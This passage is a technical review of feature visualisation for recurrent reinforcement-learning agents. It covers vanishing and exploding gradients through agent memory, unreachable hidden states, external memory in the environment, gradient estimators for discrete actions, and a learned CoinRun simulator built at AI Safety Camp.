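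They tried it on an agent that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. First they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position and 2,000 without. After most layers the probe was nearly always right. They then decomposed the preceding layer's weights in the direction that mattered most to the probe. The top positive eigenvector responded most strongly at the cheese but also to other patterns. The top negative one suppressed the responses to those other patterns but not the response to the cheese.

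The modified networks performed about as well as ordinary ones on four games, so the modification seems to reduce performance only slightly. But the method requires training a new agent and can't be applied to an existing one. The exact solution also works for only one layer at a time. Beyond the first layer, x is a patch of activations from the layer below, so the eigenvector is not a picture. Oozeer and colleagues therefore had to show where it responds in actual mazes.

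None of these methods constructs a history of what an agent with memory saw and did earlier in the level, and a generator of single frames or short stacks of frames has no way to represent one. The unfinished draft *Saliency as causality* replaces that generator with a recurrent simulator of the environment, so that gradients can flow back through whole sequences of play.

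## Optimising a sequence of inputs through the agent's memory

A simulator of the environment adds errors, so it makes sense to look at the recurrent network by itself first. Suppose a researcher can show the agent any frames in any order, whatever the agent does in response. Feature visualisation is then a search over sequences of frames. *Saliency as causality* says in an unfinished footnote that gradient methods work "in principle" for recurrent networks. The gradient through the agent's memory exists, but it can be much too small to use, and it can be smallest for the events that the agent remembers best.

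### The objective and its gradient

Let a(h_T) be the activation of interest after T frames, for example one entry of the hidden state. The problem is to choose o_1, …, o_T so as to maximise

a(h_T) − λ Σ_t R(o_t) − μ Σ_t ‖o_t − o_(t−1)‖², where h_t = f(h_(t−1), o_t)

R penalises unrealistic frames, as it does for single images. The last term is new and penalises sudden changes from one frame to the next. The researcher also has to choose T, and can either fix the starting state h_0 or let the optimiser adjust it along with the frames.

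To compute the gradient, imagine T copies of the agent's network in a row, each passing its hidden state to the next. This is an ordinary deep network with T inputs, in which every copy has the same weights. The chain rule gives the gradient of the activation for frame t:

∂a/∂o_t = (∂a/∂h_T) · J_T · J_(T−1) ⋯ J_(t+1) · (∂h_t/∂o_t), where J_s = ∂h_s/∂h_(s−1)

Each J_s is a Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the new hidden state changes when an entry of the old one changes slightly. If the hidden state has 128 entries, the table has 128 rows and 128 columns.

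Backpropagation through time computes this product efficiently. The program runs the network forward through all T frames and stores what it computed at each one. It then starts from the vector g_T = ∂a/∂h_T and works backwards with g_(s−1) = g_s · J_s. At each step, it multiplies g_s by ∂h_s/∂o_s to get the gradient for frame s, so one backward pass covers every frame. Feature visualisation keeps these gradients separate, whereas training would add up the contributions from all timesteps because the copies of the network share their weights.

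Time and storage grow in proportion to T. In the Doom task that Jaunet and colleagues studied, an episode can last 525 steps and each colour frame contains 21,504 numbers, so a whole episode can contain more than 11 million, a large but manageable amount. The repeated multiplication is a more serious problem. To reach a frame k steps before the end of the sequence, the gradient is multiplied by k Jacobians. If they mostly shrink the vector, the gradient falls exponentially with k (a vanishing gradient), and if they mostly stretch it, the gradient explodes. Both effects are easy to see in networks with a single hidden entry, where each Jacobian is a single number.

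### A memory that leaks

Take a unit that keeps nine tenths of its old value and adds the new input:

h_t = 0.9h_(t−1) + x_t, with x_t between 0 and 1

After T steps its value is

h_T = 0.9^T · h_0 + Σ_t 0.9^(T−t) · x_t

so the gradient for an input k steps before the end is 0.9^k. That is 0.35 at ten steps and 0.005 at fifty. Every gradient is positive, so the best sequence consists entirely of ones. Starting from h_0 = 0, ten ones give (1 − 0.9^10)/(1 − 0.9) = 6.51. Longer sequences approach 10 but never reach it.

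This suggests a way to choose T. The activation reaches 65 per cent of its limit after 10 steps and 95 per cent after 29. A researcher who doesn't know the unit's formula can lengthen the sequence until the activation stops rising. That length roughly indicates how far back the memory goes.

But the penalty can make the memory look shorter than it is. Suppose the objective subtracts 0.25x_t² for every input. The best value for the input k steps back is then 2 × 0.9^k, capped at 1. The last seven inputs stay at 1, but the input twenty steps back drops to 0.24. In a sequence of pictures, something would seem to fade in towards the end. Stopping gradient ascent too early has a similar effect even without a penalty, because an input 22 steps back takes about ten times as many gradient steps as the last one to reach the same value. Blank early frames are therefore weak evidence that early inputs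 don't affect a unit.

### Where the history starts

If the optimiser can also choose h_0, the activation has no upper limit. The starting value contributes 0.35h_0 to the result after ten steps, so h_0 = 100 raises the activation from 6.5 to 41, and h_0 = 1,000 raises it to 355. But no sequence of inputs that begins with an empty memory can take this unit above 10, so these high activations depend on starting memories that the unit can never have.

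Unreachable states are like the noisy images that strongly activate a classifier but don't look like any photograph. They are harder to spot, because an impossible vector of 128 numbers isn't recognisable by eye, as noise in an image is. In the leaky unit, limiting h_0 to between 0 and 10 solves the problem, because the best result after ten steps is then 10. The Doom agent's GRU keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so each is easy to limit separately, but this doesn't rule out impossible combinations. If one entry is high only when the coin is to the left and another only when it is to the right, an optimiser can still set both high while staying within the limits.

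The simplest choice is h_0 = 0. Agents usually start an episode in this state, so it is a real one, but a sequence that starts there shows only what excites the unit early in an episode.

One can also record the agent's play, take the hidden state from some moment and optimise the frames that follow. The agent can reach this state, and the researcher has the frames that led to it. The result depends on the moment chosen, so one would want to repeat the procedure from many moments. Unrealistic frames can still push the hidden state later in the sequence to values that the agent cannot reach in real play.

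Optimising h_0 makes most sense with a penalty on its distance from recorded states, such as (h_0 − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h_0 − m), where m is the average of the recorded states and C is their covariance matrix. The penalty discourages the impossible left-and-right combination, although it won't rule out every unreachable state. Optimising h_0 also leaves part of the explanation in a list of unlabelled numbers, whose meaning the method was supposed to uncover. This matters less for longer sequences in the leaky unit, because only half a per cent of h_0 remains after fifty steps, but a unit that holds its value doesn't lose its starting state in this way.

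### A memory that latches

The leaky unit forgets gradually, but an agent that needs to know whether a saw is hidden behind an enemy would do better with a switch. A simple one is

h_t = tanh(3h_(t−1) + x_t)

With no input, this unit settles at 0.995 ("on") or −0.995 ("off") and stays there indefinitely. Switching it from off to on with a single pulse takes an input of at least 2.985. The input can then return to zero, and the unit climbs to 0.995 within a few steps and stays there, so its state still records the pulse.

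The Jacobian is 3(1 − h_t²). At h_t = 0.995 it is about 0.03, so after ten steps the memory has multiplied the gradient for the pulse by less than 10⁻¹⁵. After about thirty, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. This gradient is correct even though the pulse is the only reason the unit is on, because a slightly larger or smaller pulse would have left the unit in the same state. Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, so they become less informative about an event as a unit like this stores it more reliably.

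This can also make the optimised sequence misleading. Suppose the unit starts at −0.995 and every input is zero. The gradient is about 0.01 for the last input, 0.0003 for the one before it, and smaller still for earlier inputs. Gradient ascent therefore raises the last input until the unit switches on and leaves the others almost unchanged. A researcher who sees an event only in the final frame would probably conclude that the unit reacts to what is on the screen, even though a pulse fifty steps earlier would have worked just as well.

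The same unit has the opposite problem near zero, where its Jacobian is about 3 and ten such steps would multiply the gradient by 59,049. If h_0 = 0 and the first input is 0.01, the unit reaches 0.994 by the seventh step without any further input. A researcher who starts from zero would therefore find the unit extremely sensitive, but from its "off" state a single input below 2.985 does not switch it on. A unit like this may spend almost no time near zero during play.

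Gradients this large also make the ascent unstable. From the "off" state, a pulse of 2.9 fades away but a pulse of 3.0 switches the unit on permanently, so a small step across the threshold changes the unit's state at every later time step. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, prevents the largest steps but doesn't help when the gradient has vanished.

### What gates change

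Researchers designed gated networks largely to stop gradients from vanishing during training. A GRU updates each entry of its hidden state with

h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_(t−1) + z_t · c_t

where c_t is a proposed new value and z_t is a gate between 0 and 1. The network computes both from the current frame and the previous hidden state. When z_t is close to 0, the entry keeps its old value and the gradient passes back almost undiminished. If the gate stays at 0.01, 61 per cent of the gradient remains after fifty steps along this direct path. The full Jacobian has further terms, because z_t and c_t also depend on the old state.

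The table gives the factor by which each kind of memory multiplies the gradient. The values in the last column are calculated as if the latch stayed near zero throughout, but it would do so only for a few steps.

| Steps back | GRU entry, gate at 0.01 | Leaky unit | Latch, switched on | Latch, near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 243 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 59,049 |

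The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, works on a similar principle. It keeps a second vector, the cell, and multiplies each of its entries by a "forget" gate before adding new information. The gradient passes back through the cell almost unchanged as long as the forget gate stays near 1. An LSTM's starting state therefore includes both vectors, and the cell's values have no fixed limits. If the optimiser can choose the cell freely, it may push those values very high, as it did with the leaky unit. A large enough starting value could hold the unit's output at its maximum whatever the frames contained.

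Gates don't fully remove the difficulty, because a closed gate also blocks gradients. A gate is a smooth function that flattens out near 0 and 1. At z_t = 0.01, it responds about 25 times less to a small change in its input than it does at 0.5. For example, suppose the GRU would store a saw if one appeared in frame 10, but frame 10 is currently empty and the gate is nearly shut. Gradients can flow from the end of the sequence back to frame 10, but the gradient that favours drawing a saw there must also pass through the gate, which makes it weak. Gated networks therefore give good gradients for refining an event that the agent already stores, but poor ones for discovering a new event that it would store. Starting the ascent from recorded play that contains such events should help.

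### Gradients through the memories of trained agents

In some trained agents, the gradient does reach a long way back. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, trained agents on seven kinds of simple game with pixel observations, each in one version that shows everything and another that hides some information. They then computed how strongly each pixel of each past frame o_t influences the Q-values at a later step n:

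Σ_a | ∂Q(n, a)/∂o_t |

This is the same gradient through memory that activation maximisation needs, except that it is the gradient of Q-values rather than of a unit's activation. They inspected it but did not use it to change the frames.

They also defined a "recall density", each frame's share of the total gradient, averaged over several episodes. In the fully observable versions of the tasks, the gradient was spread over the whole episode, even for balancing a pole on a cart. It should have concentrated near the end, because the current frame is enough in these versions and the agents had a connection that let them bypass their memory.

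Their agents used newer recurrent layers, built for speed, in which the factor that multiplies the old state doesn't depend on that state. The latch can't form within a single layer of this kind, which may partly explain why the gradients didn't vanish. In an agent with a GRU or an LSTM, a low recall density would be harder to interpret, because the frame that set a latch would get almost no share.

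Wang and colleagues then replayed a fixed sequence and added strong random noise to a single frame. In one example, the noise still changed the agent's preferred action 50 steps later. After 100 steps, the preferred action was the same, but the noise had pushed the Q-values below zero. They call this a proof of concept, and it comes from an easy task, but it is still a problem for feature visualisation. If one meaningless frame can disturb the memory for that long, an optimiser that can set pixels freely can probably excite a unit with a burst of noise long before the end of the sequence. The realism penalty therefore has to apply to every frame, including those where the gradient looks negligible.

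### Which moment, and how smooth a sequence

Raising a(h_T) at a single timestep often produces a momentary spike, which the optimiser can create with the final frame alone. Averaging the activation over a window of timesteps favours sustained activity. Even then, a researcher can't tell whether that activity depends on memory or is a response to something that stays in view.

One way to isolate memory is to fix the last few frames and optimise only the earlier ones. In the CoinRun example, the final five frames could come from recorded play and show only the enemy, with no saw in view. If the optimiser can still raise the unit's activation, the information must have come through the hidden state. Vanishing gradients make this test difficult, since five fixed frames reduce the gradient to 59 per cent in the leaky unit and to less than a ten-millionth in the latch. A possible remedy is to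 find a good sequence with no delay and then move the event back one frame at a time, checking that the sequence still activates the unit.

The penalty on change between frames needs similar care. Without it, nothing connects one frame to the next and the sequence may flicker, but it can also suppress changes that matter to a unit. For a unit that responds to a sudden increase d in brightness, maximising d − μd² gives d = 1/(2μ), so with μ = 1 the optimised change is only 0.5, even if the unit would respond more to a change of 1. CoinRun also has legitimate sudden changes, such as when a saw comes into view. Penalising pixel differences is a particular problem in this game because the whole background shifts when the agent runs, so the penalty would favour sequences in which the agent stands still. Trying several values of μ would at least show which parts of the sequence depend on it.

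### Sequences of words

The best-documented attempt to optimise inputs for a GRU comes from language processing. For *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) rebuilt a model with two GRUs of 1,024 units each and trained it on 566,435 image captions. One GRU predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes.

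Words can't change in small steps, so the researchers needed something continuous to optimise. They first adjusted the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. The results lay far from any real word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest one (1 would mean the same direction). They also tried optimising a probability for every word at every position, but the result can be a blend of many words, which the network never saw in training. The method that worked adds random noise g_t to the logarithm of the probabilities q_t and divides by a temperature τ:

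p_t = softmax( (log q_t + g_t) / τ )

Lowering τ slowly during the ascent makes each position converge to a single word. This serves the same purpose as a generator of game frames.

The resulting sequences activated their target units more than the best sequences found by searching a corpus, and the difference was highly significant in both GRUs and in the layers above them. The other optimisation methods did worse than the search. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the search found "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimised sequence reached 13.32 and mixed horse-riding words with motorcycling ones. The unit apparently responds to both kinds of racing, which the best corpus example didn't show. The visual network's sequences rarely contained function words such as "a" or "under". These words are very common in real captions, so corpus examples had made them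 seem important.

Poerner and colleagues also found that single entries of a GRU's hidden state make poor targets. Many different sequences can push an entry close to its limit, so any one of them shows little about the entry. The researchers instead maximised the average over groups of entries that tend to be active together. The entries in the Doom agent's GRU have the same limits, so they probably have the same problem.

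This is encouraging for the basic method, but the example sequences are only five words long, so they don't show whether it works for memories that last for dozens of steps. The measure of success was also the activation itself, on the assumption that higher is better, and adversarial noise would do well on that measure. Although every word is real, the sequences are not sentences (one begins "fangs calzone raspberries"). Studying an agent with a generator of single frames could give a similar result, in which each frame looks like CoinRun but the frames don't belong together.

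Later work on text also requires a choice of T. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applies activation maximisation to a language model without recurrence, and the first step is to choose how many word vectors to generate. The optimiser adjusts only those vectors and keeps their position information fixed, so that the result reflects meaning.

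### Films for brains and models of brains

Neuroscientists have a similar problem. To find out what a neuron responds to, they can train a network to predict the neuron's activity and then optimise an input to the network. They have done this with still images for years, and some now use video.

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) searches for two-second videos that would excite particular areas of the human visual cortex. It uses a model that predicts brain scans from the features of V-JEPA 2, a video network. The search doesn't use gradients. It describes each candidate by a list of attributes, such as subject, lighting and camera motion, and gives the description to a video generator. It keeps the 30 per cent that score best, then recombines and mutates them. It first evaluates 400 still images to find a good starting picture, then 200 videos that begin with it.

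For comparison, they adapted BrainDiVE, a method that uses gradients to guide an image generator, and tested it on two brain areas. It failed to produce meaningful videos, and the predicted responses were below the average for natural videos. This shows that a search without gradients can succeed where a gradient method fails. It doesn't show that gradients through time are useless, because the comparison involved a particular video generator and V-JEPA 2 is not recurrent. A search without gradients also helps with a latched memory, because it tries large changes, such as adding a saw, and so doesn't depend on the effect of tiny ones. However, it needs hundreds of evaluations per video and can only find features that its list of attributes can describe.

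Tang and colleagues also compared each optimised video with a still version of its first frame, a control that would be useful for agents. Movement raised the predicted response by 0.61 (in arbitrary units) in an area that processes motion, but by only 0.14 in one that responds to faces. With a recurrent agent, one could freeze an optimised sequence at the frame that produces the highest activation. If the activation barely changes, the sequence is no better an explanation than that single frame.

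Gradients can reconstruct a whole film when the target contains enough information. *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* used backpropagation to adjust a film until a model predicted the responses recorded from a mouse. It reconstructed ten natural films of ten seconds each, using recordings from five mice with about 8,000 neurons per mouse. The reconstructions had a pixel correlation of 0.57 with the originals, even though the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.301 with the neurons' activity on single trials. The activity of thousands of neurons over ten seconds constrains a film tightly, whereas feature visualisation usually maximises a single number, which very different films can raise equally well.

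Many of the newest models in this field have no recurrent hidden state. The model of mouse visual cortex in *Movie-trained transformer reveals novel response properties to dynamic stimuli in mouse visual cortex*, for example, is a transformer like V-JEPA 2, and can process many frames together. The closest precedent for a recurrent agent is the recurrent network that Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. It has 45,669 neurons, with connections copied from electron microscope reconstructions of the fruit fly. They trained its 734 free parameters by backpropagation through time to estimate motion in clips from an animated film.

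Their procedure for finding a cell's preferred stimulus avoids several of the problems above. To set the starting state for their standard tests, they show the network a grey screen until its activity settles, so the state is one that the network can reach. They then search the film clips for the clip X* that excites the cell most. Only after that do they optimise, and they don't try to raise the activation any further. They look for a new clip X′ that minimises

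Σ_n ( V(X*)[n] − V(X′)[n] )² + (1/C) Σ_n Σ_c ( X′[n, c] − 0.5 )²

Here V[n] is the cell's voltage at timestep n, c runs over the C points of the image, and 0.5 is mid-grey. The first term preserves the cell's response over the whole clip. The second greys out everything that doesn't contribute to that response. Because the optimisation starts from a real clip that already contains the cause of the response, it only has to remove what accompanies that cause.

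T4c cells are known to respond to bright edges that move upwards. The clip optimised for T4c showed a dark disc in the centre, followed by a bright edge moving upwards. For T5c, which prefers dark edges moving upwards, the clip showed a bright disc followed by a dark edge. The edges match earlier experimental findings, which is good evidence that the procedure works on this network. The discs are a prediction about the order of events, which a single image could not show.

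The fly model is much easier to study than a CoinRun agent, though. Its task depends on very recent input, and the training clips lasted less than a second. Lappalainen and colleagues set each cell's time constant to 50 milliseconds at the start of training. An isolated cell with that time constant loses 98 per cent of a change in voltage within 200 milliseconds, so its memory is far more like the leaky unit's than the latch's. The network's output also has no effect on the film, whereas an agent's actions change what happens next in a game.

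## When the agent's actions change what it sees next

An optimiser that sets every frame freely leaves out the effect of the agent's actions on later frames, so it can get the influence of an early frame badly wrong.

### Two paths from an early frame to a later activation

Write w_t for the state of the environment at time t, which covers the positions of the agent, the enemies and the saws, including those out of view. One timestep of the full system is then

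o_t = O(w_t), h_t = f(h_(t−1), o_t), a_t = A(h_t), w_(t+1) = W(w_t, a_t)

where a_t is the action. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, use nearly the same equations as a causal model of agent and environment. They add a random seed to every function to account for all the chance events. Once a researcher fixes the seed, the whole episode is deterministic. The researcher can rewind it, change one thing and run it again, and any difference must come from that change.

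Suppose the first observation changes slightly. The change reaches h_2 by two paths:

dh_2/do_1 = [ ∂h_2/∂h_1 + (∂h_2/∂o_2) · (∂o_2/∂w_2) · (∂w_2/∂a_1) · (∂a_1/∂h_1) ] · ∂h_1/∂o_1

The first term in the bracket is the path through the hidden state. The second is the path through the environment, in which the hidden state changes the action, which changes the world, which changes the next frame.

*Saliency as causality* illustrates the second path with a light switch. An agent presses the switch, the light comes on, and the agent's visual units respond, although no connection inside the network runs from its action units to its visual units. To put numbers on this, suppose

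h_1 = o_1, a_1 = h_1, o_2 = 0.8a_1, h_2 = 0.2h_1 + o_2

The sensitivity of h_2 to o_1 is 0.2 through the hidden state plus 0.8 through the light, or 1.0 in total. If o_1 rises from 1 to 1.1, h_2 also rises from 1 to 1.1. But if the researcher replays the recorded second frame, o_2 stays at 0.8, so h_2 rises only to 1.02 and the sensitivity appears to be 0.2.

The figure of 0.2 correctly measures how much of the first observation the hidden state itself carries forward. It does not measure the total influence, and can even have the opposite sign. If pressing the switch dimmed the light, so that o_2 = 1 − 0.8a_1, the total sensitivity would be −0.6, but the frozen version would still give +0.2. Gradient ascent on the frozen version would then raise o_1, which would lower h_2 in actual play.

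With an ordinary game engine, backpropagation can only give the frozen answer. The engine takes an action and returns a frame without derivatives, so the gradient stops at o_2. Rewriting the engine in a language that computes derivatives would not be enough, because much of a game consists of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent is touching a saw. Their derivatives are zero everywhere except at the boundary, where they don't exist.

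### Memory outside the agent

The environment can also hold information for a long time. If the light stays on after the agent presses the switch, the agent can check the light instead of remembering the press. This is external memory, meaning information about the past that the agent leaves in its environment and can later observe. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, an early treatment of the idea in reinforcement learning, gives the agent memory bits that it can observe and extra actions that change them. With enough bits, an agent whose policy has no memory of its own can behave optimally.

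Agents can learn to use external memory without any such help. Déletang and colleagues put agents in a maze where a floor tile at the start shows whether the reward is on the left or the right. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is soon out of view. An agent with an LSTM and one with no internal memory both reached the correct end at least 97.7 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that the memoryless agent moved to one side of the corridor when it saw the cue and then followed the nearest wall. To test this, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway through. The LSTM agent still succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, but the memoryless agent's success rate fell to 10.7 per cent for one cue and 0.4 per cent for the other.

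The cue affects the memoryless agent's final turn only through the environment. If the later frames were held fixed, the gradient of the final turn with respect to the cue would be exactly zero, even though the cue determines where the agent goes. The push is a convincing test, but it worked only because the researchers guessed correctly where the information was.

An agent's own tracks can serve the same purpose. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a folded page guarantees that the page was once unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from it without losing any information about the next observation. They also trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid. When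 the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights per action and no visible path.

But the experimenters supplied that path, and it also shows the agent the route, so it can hardly be called the agent's memory. In another of their experiments, which is more relevant here, the agent itself left a trail that slowly faded, and the reward did not encourage it to leave or follow one. An agent with 256 weights per action and a visible trail did at least as well as a larger agent without a trail. However, this held clearly at only one network size, and the agents were not recurrent, so it is unclear how much a recurrent agent would rely on such a trail when it could use its hidden state instead.

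Optimising each frame freely destroys external memory. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues list this among the reasons why feature visualisation is hard for agents in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, the slides from the project that produced the unfinished draft. In the light-switch example, suppose the optimiser can set o_1 and o_2 anywhere between 0 and 1, and incurs a penalty of 0.25o² for each. It chooses o_1 = 0.4 and o_2 = 1, so the agent barely presses the switch but the light comes on at full strength. In actual play, the second frame would have been 0.32, but the optimiser set o_2 directly instead of following the equation that links the light to the switch.

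A generator of single frames can't ensure that each frame follows from the agent's actions. A dark room and a bright room are both realistic, but for the bright room to come after the dark one, the agent's actions in the dark room must lead to it.

### The gradient through a choice of action

The light-switch agent can vary how hard it presses, but a CoinRun agent either jumps or doesn't. The network computes a score for every action, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program randomly draws one action. If a score changes slightly, the same random draw almost always produces the same action, so the derivative is zero. The derivative is also zero if the program always takes the most probable action. This second break in the gradient would remain even if the environment were differentiable.

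The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, avoids differentiating the choice. Let y be the activation of interest at the end of the episode, θ the score of an action and π(a) the probability of the action drawn. Then

∂E[y]/∂θ = E[ (y − b) · ∂log π(a)/∂θ ]

where b is any constant. The program tries actions and raises the probability of those that a high activation followed. It needs only the value of y, so it works with an ordinary game engine and gets past both breaks at once. It can also give the gradient for an early frame:

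dE[y]/do_1 = E[ ∂y/∂o_1 + (y − b) · Σ_t ∂log π(a_t)/∂o_1 ]

Both derivatives on the right hold the later frames and actions at their recorded values, so ordinary backpropagation through the agent can compute them. The first term covers the path through the hidden state, and the sum covers the path through the environment.

The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, but *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) describes its variance as prohibitively high. Suppose an agent presses a switch with probability one half, and y is 11 if it does and 10 if it doesn't. The true gradient for the score of pressing is 0.25. With b = 0, a single sample gives either 5.5 or −5, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient takes about 44,000 samples. Setting b to 10.5 removes the noise in this example, because both outcomes then give 0.25. Over a long episode no constant b works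 as well, since y also depends on all the other actions.

The Gumbel-softmax estimator makes the choice of action continuous. Adding Gumbel noise to the scores and taking the largest is equivalent to drawing an action from the softmax probabilities. The estimator replaces "take the largest" with a softmax at temperature τ, which Poerner and colleagues also used to choose words. The result is a blend, such as 0.7 of a jump and 0.3 of a step to the right. Gradients pass through it, but the environment has to respond to an action that doesn't exist in the game. Lowering τ brings the blend closer to a single action. However, *REBAR* (2017) explains that as τ approaches zero, the gradient becomes unbiased but its variance grows without bound.

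A straight-through estimator sends the environment a discrete action in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a softened version of that action in the backward pass. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) proposes a Gumbel-Softmax version for cases like reinforcement learning, where actions have to be discrete. Straight-through estimators tend to have low variance, but *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes that they are not known to be unbiased for any gradient. In the Gumbel-Softmax version, lowering the temperature τ reduces bias but increases variance, according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026).

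A simple example shows the bias. Let D be 1 if the agent presses the switch and 0 if it doesn't, and let the simulated activation be D². If the agent presses with probability 0.1, the true gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The simplest straight-through estimator multiplies this by the slope 2D, which is 2 in a tenth of the samples and 0 in the rest, so its average estimate is 0.018. If the simulator computed D instead of D², the estimate would be exactly right, even though D and D² are equal for both actions. The estimate therefore depends on how the simulator treats values of D between 0 and 1, and the game provides no data on those values.

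*Saliency as causality* mentions passing gradients through the sampling of actions but doesn't name an estimator. It also lists as a limitation that its rollouts contain only the most probable action at each step, which may exclude much of what the agent does.

### Gradients that exist but don't help

Even with both breaks repaired, the gradient has to travel around the loop many times. Let the light-switch loop repeat at every timestep, and make the light slightly stronger:

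h_(t+1) = 0.2h_t + 1.0h_t

The network alone shrinks a change to a fifth of its size at every step, so its gradient vanishes. In the closed loop, the change grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, or about 83 million over 100 steps. The products of Jacobians within the network therefore don't show whether the gradient of the whole system will explode.

A real activation can't grow like that. If it has to stay between −1 and 1, a slope of 83 million can only hold for changes smaller than about 0.00000002. Any useful step is much larger, so the gradient may be accurate and still not help the optimiser choose one. In CoinRun, a slightly brighter pixel might make the agent jump one frame earlier and land on the other side of a saw, and every frame after that would be different.

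*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) traces this kind of chaos to the eigenvalues of the system's Jacobian and finds it in recurrent networks, physics simulations and learned optimisers. In the light-switch loop, the only eigenvalue is 1.2, and any value above 1 makes the gradient grow with every step.

Sudden events cause a different error. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) consider a step function that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, with random noise added to the input. Raising the input raises the average output, but the derivative is zero in every sample, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero however many samples one takes. The score-function estimator avoids this error because it compares outputs.

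Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes backpropagation correct in principle, but in practice the estimate is often the same as before. Suppose the derivative is 1,000 in one sample out of a thousand and zero otherwise. Its average is 1, but a batch of 100 samples has a 90 per cent chance of containing only zeros. The estimate is then zero with no visible variance, so a researcher would have no reason to distrust it. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

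One can mix the two estimates:

g = α·g_1 + (1 − α)·g_0, with α = Var(g_0) / ( Var(g_0) + Var(g_1) )

Here g_1 comes from backpropagation and g_0 from the score function. If g_1 has a ninth of g_0's variance, it gets 90 per cent of the weight. With the steep ramp, the rule often puts all the weight on an estimate of zero. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce α when the two estimates disagree too much.

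The newest reply suggests that this danger is smaller in practice than it looks. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found that the safeguard needs many samples and separate tuning for each task. On standard robotics tasks, they got strong results by applying the variance rule separately at each timestep, without checking for sudden events, and empirical bias seemed to matter very little. These experiments optimised policy weights rather than frames, but the gradient passes through the same kind of loop. It is less clear that the result carries over to CoinRun, where touching a saw ends the level and the agent chooses from a short list of actions.

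Robotics researchers also shorten the span they backpropagate through. Short Horizon Actor-Critic divides an episode into segments, backpropagates within each one and uses a value function to estimate the reward that comes after it. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) adjusts the segment length according to when objects touch. Feature visualisation can use only part of this approach, because the value function predicts future reward. The researcher would have to train a separate model to predict the future activation of an arbitrary unit. Short segments also cut off the long memories that the researcher wants to study.

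### Four ways to deal with the loop

The simplest option is to ignore how the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Rupprecht and colleagues optimise a single state, which is enough to show that an agent assigns the wrong value to a state with a nearly empty oxygen meter. A single state can't show which earlier observation a recurrent agent is acting on, or how the agent's own moves led to the situation.

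A researcher can also search the real game without gradients, by running the agent through many levels, recording the activation and keeping the episodes where it is highest. Every frame is real and every action has its true consequences, so external memory stays intact. Rare causes take many levels to find this way. If only one level in 10,000 contains the right arrangement of objects, it takes about 30,000 random levels to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Editing levels should work better, for example by moving a saw one tile and keeping the change if the activation rises. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues use already allows the necessary resets, branches and interventions.

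Like the video search of Tang and colleagues, this level search handles latched memories but can find only what its building blocks, here those of the level editor, can express. Nobody seems to have published a feature visualisation study that searches game levels like this. Such a study would be worthwhile because a small game like CoinRun runs quickly, and the search would provide a baseline that any gradient method should beat to justify its extra complications.

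The third option is an environment that is differentiable from the start, which *Saliency as causality* suggests for future agents. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) defines such an environment as having continuous states and actions, and a differentiable function that maps a state and an action to the next state. This suits a robot whose state consists of positions and velocities and whose actions are torques, but not a coin that the agent has either collected or not.

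Bozkurt and colleagues soften yes-or-no conditions of this kind by replacing a label that is true when some quantity g(s) exceeds zero with a probability that rises smoothly as g(s) increases. They prove a bound on how far the softened rewards can differ from the original ones, and their agents achieved up to twice the returns of agents trained on the discrete version. A game designer could treat the coin in the same way. A gentle slope would give useful gradients but change the rules of the game, and making it steep enough to preserve the rules would bring back empirical bias. This approach doesn't help with an existing CoinRun agent unless the agent behaves the same way in the softened game.

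The project behind the draft took the fourth option and trained a differentiable simulator of the environment. According to its 2021 summary for AI Safety Camp, the agent runs inside the simulation, so its actions affect later frames and gradients can pass back through both the actions and the frames. If the simulator has learned what the switch does, the optimiser can no longer turn on the light without the agent pressing the switch. The simulator works with existing agents and needs only recorded play, not the game's code. But it doesn't make the choice of action differentiable, and a long rollout through an accurate simulator can be as chaotic as the game.

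## Generating whole episodes with the agent inside the generator

Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick built this simulator in 2021 at the fifth AI Safety Camp, an online programme where new collaborators work on a research project together for about four months. They used it to generate whole episodes of CoinRun that raise or lower a chosen quantity inside a recurrent agent.

### A summary, some slides and a draft

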